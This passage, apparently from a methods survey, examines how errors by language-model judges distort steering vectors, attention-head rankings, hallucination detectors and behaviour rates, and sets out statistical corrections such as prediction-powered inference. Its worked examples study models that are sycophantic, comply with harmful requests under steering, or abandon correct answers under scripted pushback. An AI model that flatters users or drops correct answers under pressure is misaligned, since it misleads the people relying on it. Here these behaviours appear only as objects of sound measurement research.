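Bodin and colleagues checked their judge on a much larger set of steered outputs, but against other automatic scorers. Their judge, Gemma-2-27B, chose between four labels: refusal, compliance, off-topic and gibberish. Off-topic and gibberish outputs counted neither as successful jailbreaks nor as unnecessary refusals.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
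|---|---|---|
| Responses | 45,200 | 28,400 |
| Other scorer | Classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark | Search for stock refusal phrases |
| Agreement | 94.9% | 85.2% |
| Kappa | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Rate according to the judge | 10.0% complied | 46.3% refused |
| Rate according to the other scorer | 11.5% harmful | 34.4% refused |

The rates and the agreement together determine how often each scorer flagged a response that the other did not. On harmful requests, both flagged about 8.2% of responses, the classifier alone flagged 3.3%, and the judge alone flagged 1.8%. So the judge passed over more than a quarter of the responses the classifier called harmful, even though the two agreed on nearly 95% of all responses. On harmless requests, the judge counted about 13% of responses as refusals although they contained no stock phrase, and the phrase search flagged 1.5% that the judge did not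 count as refusals. The judge may well be right in most of these cases, but Bodin and colleagues report no human labels to confirm this.

The comparison combines all steering strengths, and the outputs change drastically between them. The table below shows the labels at different strengths for one of the vectors, applied to the model Tülu-3-8B on HarmBench's harmful requests. The last column comes from a separate test for repetition.

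| Steering strength | Complied, according to the judge | Degenerate text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 1% |
| 6 | 79% | 0% |
| 8 | 91% | 27% |
| 10 | 62% | 78% |
| 12 | 26% | 100% |

At strength 12 every response was degenerate, yet the judge labelled a quarter of them as compliance, although "gibberish" was one of its options. These labels may be consistent with the judge's rules, under which a response counts as compliance once it begins to fulfil the request, since a response can do that well before it starts repeating itself. Even so, a "gibberish" option is not enough to keep broken text out of the results. To handle this, Bodin and colleagues count a prompt as successfully steered only if the response also passes the repetition test, and they mark strengths at which more than 10% of responses degenerate. They acknowledge that their error bars don't account for the judge's mistakes.

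### Which altered outputs to read

A random sample from the whole experiment tends to include too few answers from the comparison that matters most. In Alam's audit, three quarters of the human labels went to the random-head arms, and only about ten labels went to the arms in which the bias heads were masked. The main comparison used 80 short answers per model in each condition, with and without the bias heads, for a total of 320. One person could label all of them, so this comparison doesn't need a judge.

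In larger experiments, the audit has to sample outputs, and it should take extra ones of the kinds that the intervention makes more common. These include answers longer than the judge's window or the generation limit, answers that get no label, and answers that a repetition test flags. The audit should also cover arms that the researchers exclude from the results, since they usually exclude an arm because of a claim about its text. The audit would need about 60 answers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 90% to 70%, but Alam had 23 long ones.

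If an experiment varies the strength of the intervention, each strength needs its own sample, with more labels where the measured effect changes fastest. Annotators should read many of the outputs labeled positive at low and moderate strengths, where loosely related words may be most common.

In a paired experiment, the measured effect depends only on the answers whose labels changed, so those labels are especially important to check. The main complement-set result consists of 21 changed answers across the two models. Checking it would take 42 human labels, one for each answer before and after masking. It would also take human labels for a random sample of the unchanged pairs, because the judge may have made the same mistake twice or missed a real change.

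## How does label error change the direction or heads that a study finds?

When a researcher computes a difference-in-means direction, every mislabelled output goes into the wrong average. How much this changes the direction depends on which outputs the judge mislabels.

### Errors that only shorten the direction

Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean activations of outputs that truly show the behaviour and of those that don't. Suppose a share $a$ of the labelled positives are wrong, and a share $b$ of the labelled negatives. Suppose also that the judge's mistakes within each true class have nothing to do with the activations. The mislabelled outputs then have the same average as the rest of their class, so the two group averages are

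$$\bar h_+ = (1-a)\mu_+ + a\mu_-, \qquad \bar h_- = (1-b)\mu_- + b\mu_+,$$

and subtracting gives

$$\bar h_+ - \bar h_- = (1-a-b)(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Label error shortens the direction but doesn't change its orientation as long as $a + b < 1$. With $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.20$, the direction has 70% of its true length. It vanishes when $a + b = 1$ and reverses when $a + b > 1$.

The same arithmetic appears in an older paper on classifiers, *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015). For one loss function, the best linear scorer is the average of each example's features multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. Using this scorer amounts to assigning each example to the class with the nearer mean. Flipping each label with probability $\rho$ multiplies the average by $1 - 2\rho$ and does not change its direction.

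Rescaling the direction to unit length completely hides the loss of length. Directional ablation uses only the unit vector, so with enough data, clean and noisy labels lead to the same ablation. Steering adds $\alpha v$, so a vector at 70% of its clean-label length produces a shift 70% as large for the same $\alpha$, but a researcher who tunes $\alpha$ will compensate without noticing.

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested this on three models and six behaviours, such as power-seeking. For each behaviour, they used 800 training pairs, each with one response that showed the trait and one that didn't, and swapped the labels in a growing share of them. They scored steering by logit differences, so a judge's errors could not affect the outcome. The formula predicts that swapping 20% of pairs leaves 60% of the vector's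 length, and swapping 40% leaves 20%. As predicted, the vector shrank a great deal while its angle barely changed. For most behaviours, steering weakened noticeably once swaps passed 20%, probably because they had tuned the steering strength on the clean vector and kept it fixed. They note that retuning would make steering almost immune to such swaps. Because they swapped the pairs at random, the experiment confirms the algebra but doesn't show that a real judge's mistakes are random.

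### Rare behaviours and small samples

The shares $a$ and $b$ depend on both the judge's error rates and how common the behaviour is. When non-cases are common, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than there are true cases. The table is for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10.

| True rate of the behaviour | $a$ | $b$ | Length kept | Cosine with the true direction |
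|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rate, perfect labels | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The last column shows why a shorter direction still matters. Averages over a limited number of outputs contain sampling noise, and the noise doesn't shrink along with the signal. If activations have $d$ dimensions with variance $\sigma^2$ in each, and each group has $n$ outputs, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly

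$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{k\,\lVert v\rVert}{\sqrt{k^2\lVert v\rVert^2 + 2d\sigma^2/n}}, \qquad k = 1-a-b.$$

The table uses 4,096 dimensions, 200 outputs per group and a true direction 12.8 times as long as $\sigma$. Matching the accuracy of perfect labels takes $1/k^2$ times as many outputs, or ten times as many when the behaviour occurs in 5% of replies. Rescaling the estimated direction to unit length can't help, because it multiplies the noise and the signal by the same factor.

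### A method that ignores swapped labels

Some methods avoid averaging altogether. ProFS, which Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, removes toxicity from a model by editing its weights. It starts from pairs of sentences, one toxic and one not, and subtracts their activations to get a difference $t_i$ for each pair. It then finds the few directions along which these differences are largest, after removing the component shared by ordinary text. Those directions depend only on the sum

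$$\sum_i t_i t_i^{\top}.$$

Swapping the labels of a pair turns $t_i$ into $-t_i$, and the two minus signs cancel in the product. A pair that differs by (3, 1) therefore contributes the same amount as a pair that differs by (−3, −1).

With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered the measured toxicity of GPT-2 medium from 48% to 27%. The result hardly changed when Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in half of the pairs, which would reduce a difference in means to zero. Their comparison method, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on the same pairs and performed worse after the swaps.

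This protection is limited. The directions found this way have no sign, so a study can remove them but can't tell from them which way toxicity increases. Swaps also change the average of the sentences labelled non-toxic, which is used in the step that removes ordinary text. But Uppaal and colleagues assume that toxic and non-toxic sentences share nearly the same average direction, and their measurements on GPT-2 support this. More importantly, the argument applies only to swaps within matched pairs. A judge that labels separate replies produces no pairs, and if the members of many pairs differ in length or topic, those differences enter the sum whatever the labels are.

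### When the judge favours long answers

Suppose 200 replies are sycophantic and 200 are not, with equal numbers of long and short replies in each group. The judge is more likely to label a reply sycophantic if it is long.

| | Long replies flagged | Short replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Not sycophantic | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

In a toy example, the activations have two dimensions. The first is 1 for sycophantic replies and 0 for others, and the second is +1 for long replies and −1 for short ones. The true sycophancy direction is (1, 0), since length is unrelated to sycophancy here.

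The judge flags 200 replies, of which 170 are sycophantic and 125 are long. Of the 200 it doesn't flag, 30 are sycophantic and 75 are long. Along the sycophancy axis, the group averages are 0.85 and 0.15, a difference of 0.7. Along the length axis they are 0.25 and −0.25, a difference of 0.5. The cosine between the measured direction and the true one is

$$\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.5^2}} \approx 0.81,$$

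which is an angle of about 36 degrees. A judge that made the same number of errors in each class without regard to length would give (0.7, 0), which points exactly the right way. Both judges agree with gold labels on 85% of replies. Collecting more replies makes things worse in a sense, as the estimate settles more firmly on the wrong direction.

Ablating the measured direction would leave about a third of the sycophancy signal and shift the activations toward those of short replies. The activation difference between a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic reply is (1, 0), and removing its component along the measured direction leaves (0.34, −0.47). If the model then writes shorter replies, the same judge will flag fewer of them, which is an example of the construct circularity that Alam described.

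When the researcher knows that reply length biases the judge, a simple correction is to take the difference in means within bands of similar length and then average the results. In this example, the difference along the sycophancy axis is 0.80 among long replies and 0.69 among short ones, and the difference along the length axis is zero. This correction doesn't work for a bias that nobody has thought to measure. Even perfect labels can give a direction that includes length, because sycophantic replies may really be longer.

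Confusing the target with a related behaviour has a similar effect. Anderson and colleagues replaced some of their training pairs with pairs for a different behaviour, which turned the steering vector toward that behaviour. When the vectors for the two behaviours pointed in roughly opposite directions, steering with the mixed vector tended to produce less of the intended behaviour and more of the other. In a calculated example, suppose 30% of pairs come from a behaviour whose vector is as long as the target's and has a cosine of −0.67 with it. The mixed vector then has a cosine of 0.91 with the target and only 55% of its length. If the cosine between the two behaviours is +0.80 instead, the mixed vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the target. A judge that counts ordinary politeness as sycophancy would probably cause this second kind of error, which is small and hard to spot.

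Anderson and colleagues could undo much of the damage by replacing the ordinary average with a robust one, which gives less weight to activations far from the centre of their group. This nearly restored steering after examples of an opposed behaviour were mixed in, and after labels were swapped, except at a 40% swap rate. The results were less consistent when the mixed-in behaviour was similar, perhaps because those examples don't look like outliers, which may also be true of long replies.

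### Heads that rise in the ranking

Many studies rank heads by how well each one predicts the label, as Genadi and colleagues did for sycophancy. Label errors affect such a ranking in much the same way as they affect a direction. To see how, take a head's AUROC and draw one labelled positive and one labelled negative at random. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both labels are right, and with probability $ab$ both are wrong and the order reverses. Otherwise both outputs belong to the same true class and the order is a coin toss. If the errors are unrelated to the head's score, this works out to

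$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac12 = (1-a-b)\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac12\right).$$

The heads stay in the right order on average, but the gaps between their scores shrink while sampling noise stays about the same, so which heads near the cut-off are selected depends more on chance.

A biased judge can cause a study to rank the wrong head highest. In the length example, a head that tracks sycophancy regardless of length, with a true AUROC of 0.65, would have a measured AUROC of 0.605. A head that only separates long replies from short ones has a true AUROC of 0.50 for sycophancy, but its measured AUROC would be higher, at 0.625. Alam addressed this possibility by checking whether bias heads were really length heads.

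### Detectors that looked better with worse labels

The same problem is widespread in research on hallucination detection. A detector scores each answer using the model's probabilities or activations, and researchers test those scores against labels that mark each answer right or wrong. Many papers took those labels from ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. A common rule treats any answer with a ROUGE-L score below 0.3 as a hallucination.

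This rule penalises long answers heavily. If the reference is a single word, a correct answer of $n$ words scores $2/(n+1)$, so any correct answer of six words or more counts as wrong. A twelve-word sentence that correctly gives 1813 as the publication date of *Pride and Prejudice* scores 0.15.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports how the AUROC of established detectors changed when GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels instead. The researchers used answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average AUROC across these sets for prompts without worked examples.

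| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
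| Answer length alone | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

The first three detectors measure how uncertain the model is, and the next three measure patterns in its activations. All six scored lower on Mistral, by 5 to 17 points, while three scored higher on Llama. Perplexity had the largest drop on any single dataset, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%.

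On NQ-Open, ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct. By the judge's labels, then, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE counted as hallucinations were correct. Errors that common would have pulled every detector's AUROC toward 0.5 if they were unrelated to the detector's scores. Most detectors instead had a higher AUROC with ROUGE labels, which suggests that the errors were correlated with the scores. Answer length probably explains this, since ROUGE penalizes long answers and Eigenscore's values correlated with length at 0.83 and 0.89 on the two models. Repeating sentences within the answers, which adds no information, also raised an AUROC measured against ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964 with four repetitions.

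The judge's labels are more accurate than ROUGE's but still contain many errors. Three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers with a kappa of 0.80. The judge had an F1 score of 0.83 against their labels, compared with 0.57 for ROUGE, but more than a quarter of its positive labels were wrong according to the annotators. An appendix describes the 200 answers as ones on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, yet both have a recall of 0.957, which would be impossible if they gave opposite yes-or-no labels to every answer. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the judge beats ROUGE on this sample, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the judge's error rate elsewhere. Length alone still reached 0.64 with the judge's labels, so wrong answers probably do tend to be longer, and the performance of a detector that tracks length isn't entirely an artefact.

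*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with eight detectors, four models and seven ways of labelling answers. Answer length competed well with real detectors when labels came from word overlap, but ranked last when language-model judges supplied the labels. On 450 answers that four people had each labelled, the language-model judges agreed with people better than the other labelling methods did. The paper also proved that any bias shared by the labels and the scores distorts the ranking of detectors.

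They also warn that if the same language model labels the answers and supplies the detector's scores, its labelling errors are likely to correlate with those scores, although this matters less when errors are rare. The warning applies to any study that takes both its labels and its activations from the subject model. The model's activations may reflect the same false beliefs that lead it to mark its own wrong answers correct, so a "truth" direction built from these labels could separate what the model treats as true from what it treats as false. That might be interesting, but it would be a different finding from a direction that separates true answers from false ones.

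### A direction that failed its tests

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model is about to give up a correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B answered trivia questions and then received one of four scripted objections: simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, or a claim that everyone else disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which answer the model settled on. When their first answer was correct, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%. Llama also dropped its answer without choosing another in 8.2% of cases, compared with 1.4% for Qwen, and Aamir and Bin Adil excluded these cases when computing the direction.

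Using the judge instead of a string rule changed 134 of 772 labels for Qwen and 170 of 792 for Llama, and raised measured capitulation by about 18 and 24 points, respectively. The string rule looks for the correct answer in the reply, so it misses capitulations such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which mentions the correct answer, Mars, but rejects it.

Such one-sided errors could have distorted a direction less than they distorted the rate. Eighteen percentage points of Qwen's 636 initially correct cases is about 114 cases. If the string rule had added all of these to the 361 cases where the model held firm, $b$ would be 0.24, and the direction would lose about a quarter of its length. It would also rotate if the model's activations already differ before a reply that repeats the old answer. Aamir and Bin Adil built their direction from the judge's labels and don't report one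 built from the string rule's labels, so the size of any rotation is unknown.

They recorded activations at the last token before the second reply. For each question on which a model sometimes switched and sometimes held firm, they took the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes. They then averaged these differences over questions so that the topic would not influence the direction. The direction looked promising on the cases used to compute it, with an AUROC of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.71 for Llama.

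Cases from the same question are near-duplicates, so a fair test has to hold out whole questions. Aamir and Bin Adil did this and repeated the procedure 20 times with the labels shuffled within each question. The threshold in the table is the average of the shuffled results plus two standard deviations.

| Data | Cases | AUROC on the same cases | AUROC on held-out questions | Shuffled-label threshold |
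|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pilot | 52 | 0.814 | 0.53 | not passed |
| Qwen, full sample | 355 | 0.623 | 0.582 | 0.574 |
| Llama, full sample | 313 | 0.708 | 0.548 | 0.581 |

Qwen's 0.81 and 0.582 appear together in the paper's summary, but they come from different samples. With 1,536 dimensions and only 52 cases in the pilot, a difference in means could separate almost any labelling of its own data. Collecting more cases removed most of the apparent signal, even when no data were held out. Qwen's final 0.582 is barely above the threshold and is the best of 28 layers, so the excess may be luck. Neither model came near the 0.70 that Aamir and Bin Adil had required in advance, and they did not test an ablation.

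The positive control applied the same procedure to prompts with and without an objection, and it separated the two perfectly on held-out questions in both models. This rules out a broken pipeline. It is weaker evidence that the procedure can detect a faint signal, because the two kinds of prompt differ obviously in length and format. A control of medium difficulty would be more informative.

Label errors probably don't explain the failure. By the AUROC formula above, a direction with a true value of 0.70 would measure 0.582 only if $a + b$ were about 0.59. Errors on that scale seem unlikely from a judge sorting short trivia answers, even allowing for the harm that wrong labels do to the direction itself. But no one compared the judge with a full set of human labels. Aamir and Bin Adil read all 11 of the pilot's "retracted" and "unclear" verdicts and a sample of later ones, but they excluded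 such cases from the direction, and no human systematically checked the labels that defined it.

### A bug that no statistic would forgive

The first judged run of the Qwen pilot returned 190 verdicts of CORRECT, 10 of RETRACTED and none of INCORRECT. That implied a small model had answered every trivia question correctly, but Aamir and Bin Adil had already read replies in which it settled on a wrong answer. The judge was working, but the code that read its verdicts searched for CORRECT first. Because INCORRECT contains that word, the code recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. They fixed it by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. They had saved the transcripts, so they only had to grade them again.

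This bug was easy to catch because it left a whole category empty. If the judge had written "wrong" for half of the negative verdicts and "incorrect" for the other half, the same code would have misread only some of them, and the totals might have looked plausible. Before using the labels, it takes a minute to count each verdict and another to compare a few dozen parsed labels with the judge's raw text.

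### What cross-validation leaves in

Overfitting and label error need different tests. Holding out questions shows whether a direction has overfit its training data, but not whether the judge favours long answers. A direction that mostly tracks length would also predict the judge's labels on held-out questions and outperform a shuffled-label baseline.

A text-only baseline can catch some of this. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) used one to test hallucination detectors. On HaluEval, a benchmark whose prompts contain both the correct and the hallucinated answer, a simple comparison of word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to the model. The paper's own activation probe scored 0.96 on HaluEval and 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. HaluEval's labels weren't necessarily wrong, but they were so easy to predict from the wording that a high score revealed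 little about the model's internals.

A researcher with a new direction can run a similar check by predicting the judge's labels from reply length, opening words and the type of prompt. If these features predict the labels as well as the direction does, the direction may contain little else. If the direction does better, it could still be tracking a subtler bias in the judge's labels. The researcher can test for this by scoring the direction against gold labels on held-out replies, including long replies that aren't sycophantic and short ones that are.

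## Can a small set of human labels correct the result?

A researcher who has audited a judge can use its error rates to work back from the reported rate of a behaviour to the true one. A judge with false-positive rate $f$ and Youden's $J$ reports a rate of $q = f + Jp$ when the true rate is $p$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\hat p = \frac{q - f}{J}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. It removes the false effect in the earlier example, where an ablation left sycophancy at 0.60 but made the judge miss more of it. The judge's labels gave a rate of 0.59 before the ablation and 0.47 after. Correcting each arm with the judge's error rates for that arm gives (0.59 − 0.05)/0.90 = 0.60 before and (0.47 − 0.05)/0.70 = 0.60 after.

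### What the correction costs

All the numbers in the formula are estimates. If the judge labels $N$ replies and a separate audit contains $n_1$ true cases and $n_0$ non-cases, the variance of the corrected rate is about

$$V = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{p^2\, s(1-s)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}\right],$$

where $s$ is the judge's sensitivity. More judge labels shrink only the first term. Lee and colleagues turn this into a confidence interval,

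$$\tilde p + d \pm z\sqrt{\tilde V}, \qquad d = 2z^2\left[\frac{\tilde p\,\tilde s(1-\tilde s)}{\tilde n_1} - \frac{(1-\tilde p)\tilde f(1-\tilde f)}{\tilde n_0}\right],$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The tildes mark values computed after adding a few imaginary labels, which keeps small audits from giving overconfident intervals. The audited cases gain one flagged and one unflagged reply, the audited non-cases gain the same, and the judge's own $N$ labels gain about two of each kind. The term $d$ shifts the centre slightly. For the ablated arm above, with 500 judge labels and an audit of 60 cases and 40 non-cases, the interval runs from 0.48 to 0.73.

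In simulations with 1,000 judge labels and 200 human labels, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw labels almost never did. Lee and colleagues tested the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the intervals contained the human win rate in 95 to 99% of random splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

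Dividing by $J$ makes the estimate unstable when the judge is weak. Rare behaviours are also hard to measure, because a small error in $f$ can shift the estimate by more than the true rate. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5% of replies, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 flags 14% of them. If a small audit, by chance, estimates the false-positive rate at 0.15, the corrected rate is (0.14 − 0.15)/0.75, or −1.3%. Lee and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero, which keeps the rate within the possible range but doesn't make it more informative.

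It may be better to ignore the judge and count the cases in the audit. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats a count based on the same number of human labels, assuming unlimited judge labels. If the judge is equally accurate on cases and non-cases, their condition requires a $J$ of at least 0.71 for a behaviour that occurs half the time and 0.86 for one that occurs 10% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval.

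How the audit divides between cases and non-cases also affects the width. For a fairly accurate judge, Lee and colleagues recommend about

$$n_0 = \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-s}}\; n_1.$$

In the ablated arm, this means reading about twice as many cases as non-cases, because the judge's sensitivity is less certain than its specificity. Researchers can't tell which replies are cases before reading them, so they can only approach this ratio by sampling more of the replies that the judge flagged. They must then weight the audit to correct for that oversampling.

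### One audit for both arms

Reusing error rates from one audit can enlarge a false effect, although it means new arms need no human labels. Suppose a researcher pools the audits of the two arms in the null example and gets a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, so $J$ is 0.80. The corrected rates are 0.675 before the ablation and 0.525 after it. The false effect is then 15 points, compared with 12 points in the uncorrected labels.

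If the correction uses the same error rates for both arms, $f$ cancels and the corrected effect is $(q_1 - q_0)/J$. When $J$ is between 0 and 1, the correction therefore makes the effect larger without changing its sign. This is right if the judge's error rates really are the same in both arms. If they differ, the correction magnifies the spurious part of the effect along with the real part.

Fiedler tested shared and separate calibration on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judges labeled whether the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B led to the correct answer, after the final answer letter had been removed. The reference labels came from the answer key. For shared calibration, Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large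 as judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

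In biology, the raw labels already put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error, from 17.5 points to 37.8. The judge's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so a check would have given plenty of warning. The mathematics result is more worrying because $J$ was 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero. The shared correction still produced a confident difference between two equally good models, so failing to detect a difference in error rates is not good evidence that they are equal.

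Fiedler's simulations show the same problem. With a true difference of 5 points and one model's $J$ at 0.30, the shared correction became less accurate than the raw labels when the other model's $J$ was 0.60.

Fiedler ends with a reporting checklist. A paper should state what quantity it estimates and whether it has corrected the judge's labels, and treat a comparison as a separate problem from a single rate. It should say whether the compared models share calibration data, how many labels that data contains, and which sources of randomness the intervals cover. It should also report sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, and the difference in $J$ with an interval. If these values look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a better answer. All of this also applies to ablation experiments, with "arm" in place of "model".

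### Adding back what the judge got wrong

Prediction-powered inference, the last row of the table, uses the audit without dividing by $J$. In each arm, the researcher averages the judge's labels over all $N$ outputs, draws a random subset of $n$ outputs for people to label, and works out the average difference between the human label $y$ and the judge's label $\hat y$ on that subset. Adding the two averages gives

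$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} \hat y_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (y_i - \hat y_i).$$

Suppose the judge flags 47% of 2,000 replies from the ablated model. The audit of 100 of these replies happens to contain 64 true cases, slightly more than the expected 60. The judge flags 48 of them and wrongly flags 2 other replies, for a total of 50. The human rate in the audit is 64% and the judge's is 50%, so we add the 14-point difference to 47% and get an estimate of 61%. The human labels alone would have given 64%. The judge also flagged a higher share of replies in the audit than in the full set, so subtracting its rate removes most of the sampling error.

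The method works with any judge because the audited subset is random. On average, the difference between human and judge labels in the subset equals the difference in the whole arm, so the judge's errors cancel. If a judge labelled every reply sycophantic, the uncorrected rate would be 100%, and the audit would subtract the share of audited replies that people labelled as not sycophantic. Each arm needs its own audit. Applying the unaltered arm's correction of about 1 point to the ablated arm would leave its rate at 48%.

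A bad judge costs precision instead. If the judge labels replies by tossing a coin, the differences $y - \hat y$ vary about twice as much as the human labels do, so the estimate is worse than a plain count of the audit. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by multiplying every judge label in the formula by a weight $\lambda$. As Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out, the best weight is

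$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, \hat y)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(\hat y)}.$$

For yes-or-no labels, the covariance is $p(1-p)J$, so a judge with a $J$ of zero gets no weight and only the human labels remain. The formulas average the judge's labels over only the unaudited outputs, but including the audited ones would make little difference when the audit is a small share of the total.

The next table applies all of these methods to the null example, where the true change is zero. It assumes that each arm has 500 replies labelled only by the judge and 100 more labelled by both the judge and people, and that the audit finds exactly the expected errors.

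| Method | Estimated change (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12 | 3.1 |
| Shared error rates | −15 | 4.0 |
| Separate error rates | 0 | 7.0 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 6.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 5.5 |
| PPI++ | 0 | 4.7 |

The two wrong estimates have the smallest standard errors. Correcting with separate error rates gives the right answer, but it is no more precise than using the 200 human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence of how common the behaviour is. Prediction-powered inference uses the labels for both purposes.

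*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested prediction-powered inference on real data by repeatedly resampling six sets of machine translations that people had scored in full. When translation systems were compared using only a language-model judge's scores, the 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals, which combine the same judge's scores with a sample of human scores, contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from those human scores alone.

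In Fiedler's biology result, an apparent exception, the interval missed the true difference of 4.8 points. Gemma's accuracy was estimated at 81% when it was really 77%, and an unlucky draw of questions probably explains more of that overestimate than the judging does. The formula gives Gemma's judge labels a weight of less than 0.1, so the estimate is almost entirely the share of correct answers in the labelled questions, and both judges led to nearly the same overestimate.

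### How many human labels to collect

The same theory tells a researcher how many replies people need to read. If $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge labels in an arm, the variance of the PPI++ estimate with $N$ unaudited replies is

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{n+N}\right], \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{p(1-p)J^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

When $N$ is very large, only the first term matters, and the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction $\rho^2$. For example, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sycophancy from 40% to 30% would require about 354 human-labelled replies per arm without a judge. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10 reduces this to 136 with unlimited judge labels, or about 150 with 2,000 per arm. In simulations by Yiqun Chen and colleagues, the gains levelled off at about 10 to 20 judge labels per human label.

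The saving in human labels shrinks quickly as the behaviour becomes rarer. The same judge would save 64% of the labels for a behaviour that occurs half the time, 25% for one that occurs 5% of the time, and 7% for one that occurs 1% of the time. Yiqun Chen and colleagues saw this with skin images, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. Their best classifier ranked images fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but reduced the required labels only from 1,334 to 1,296.

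Choosing how many labels to collect requires a value of $\rho$ for each arm, which has to come from a pilot audit. These values may differ a lot between arms. In the null example, $\rho^2$ is 0.80 for the unaltered model and 0.47 for the ablated one, so someone who planned from the unaltered model alone would collect too few labels.

If both arms use the same prompts, annotators should read both replies to each selected prompt. The method is then applied to the change in label between the two replies, and the number of human labels saved depends on how closely the judge's changes correlate with the human ones. This correlation is usually lower than the correlation between the labels themselves, because judge errors produce false switches. For the earlier ablation that cured 30% of prompts and harmed none, using the judge would reduce the human labels needed by 43% in a paired design and about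 60% with separate samples. The paired design would still need about 30% fewer labels than separate samples because its variance is smaller to begin with. Gao and colleagues also found that pairing reduced the variance for at least 92% of the combinations of systems and scoring methods in each of their translation datasets.

Very small audits can still give unreliable results. Yiqun Chen and colleagues found their approximations least reliable below about 25 human labels. In simulations with heavy-tailed scores, Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test reported too many false effects when few outputs had human scores. They recommend a permutation test, which compares the actual result with results obtained by randomly flipping the signs of the paired differences. This test assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

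### Reading more of the difficult replies

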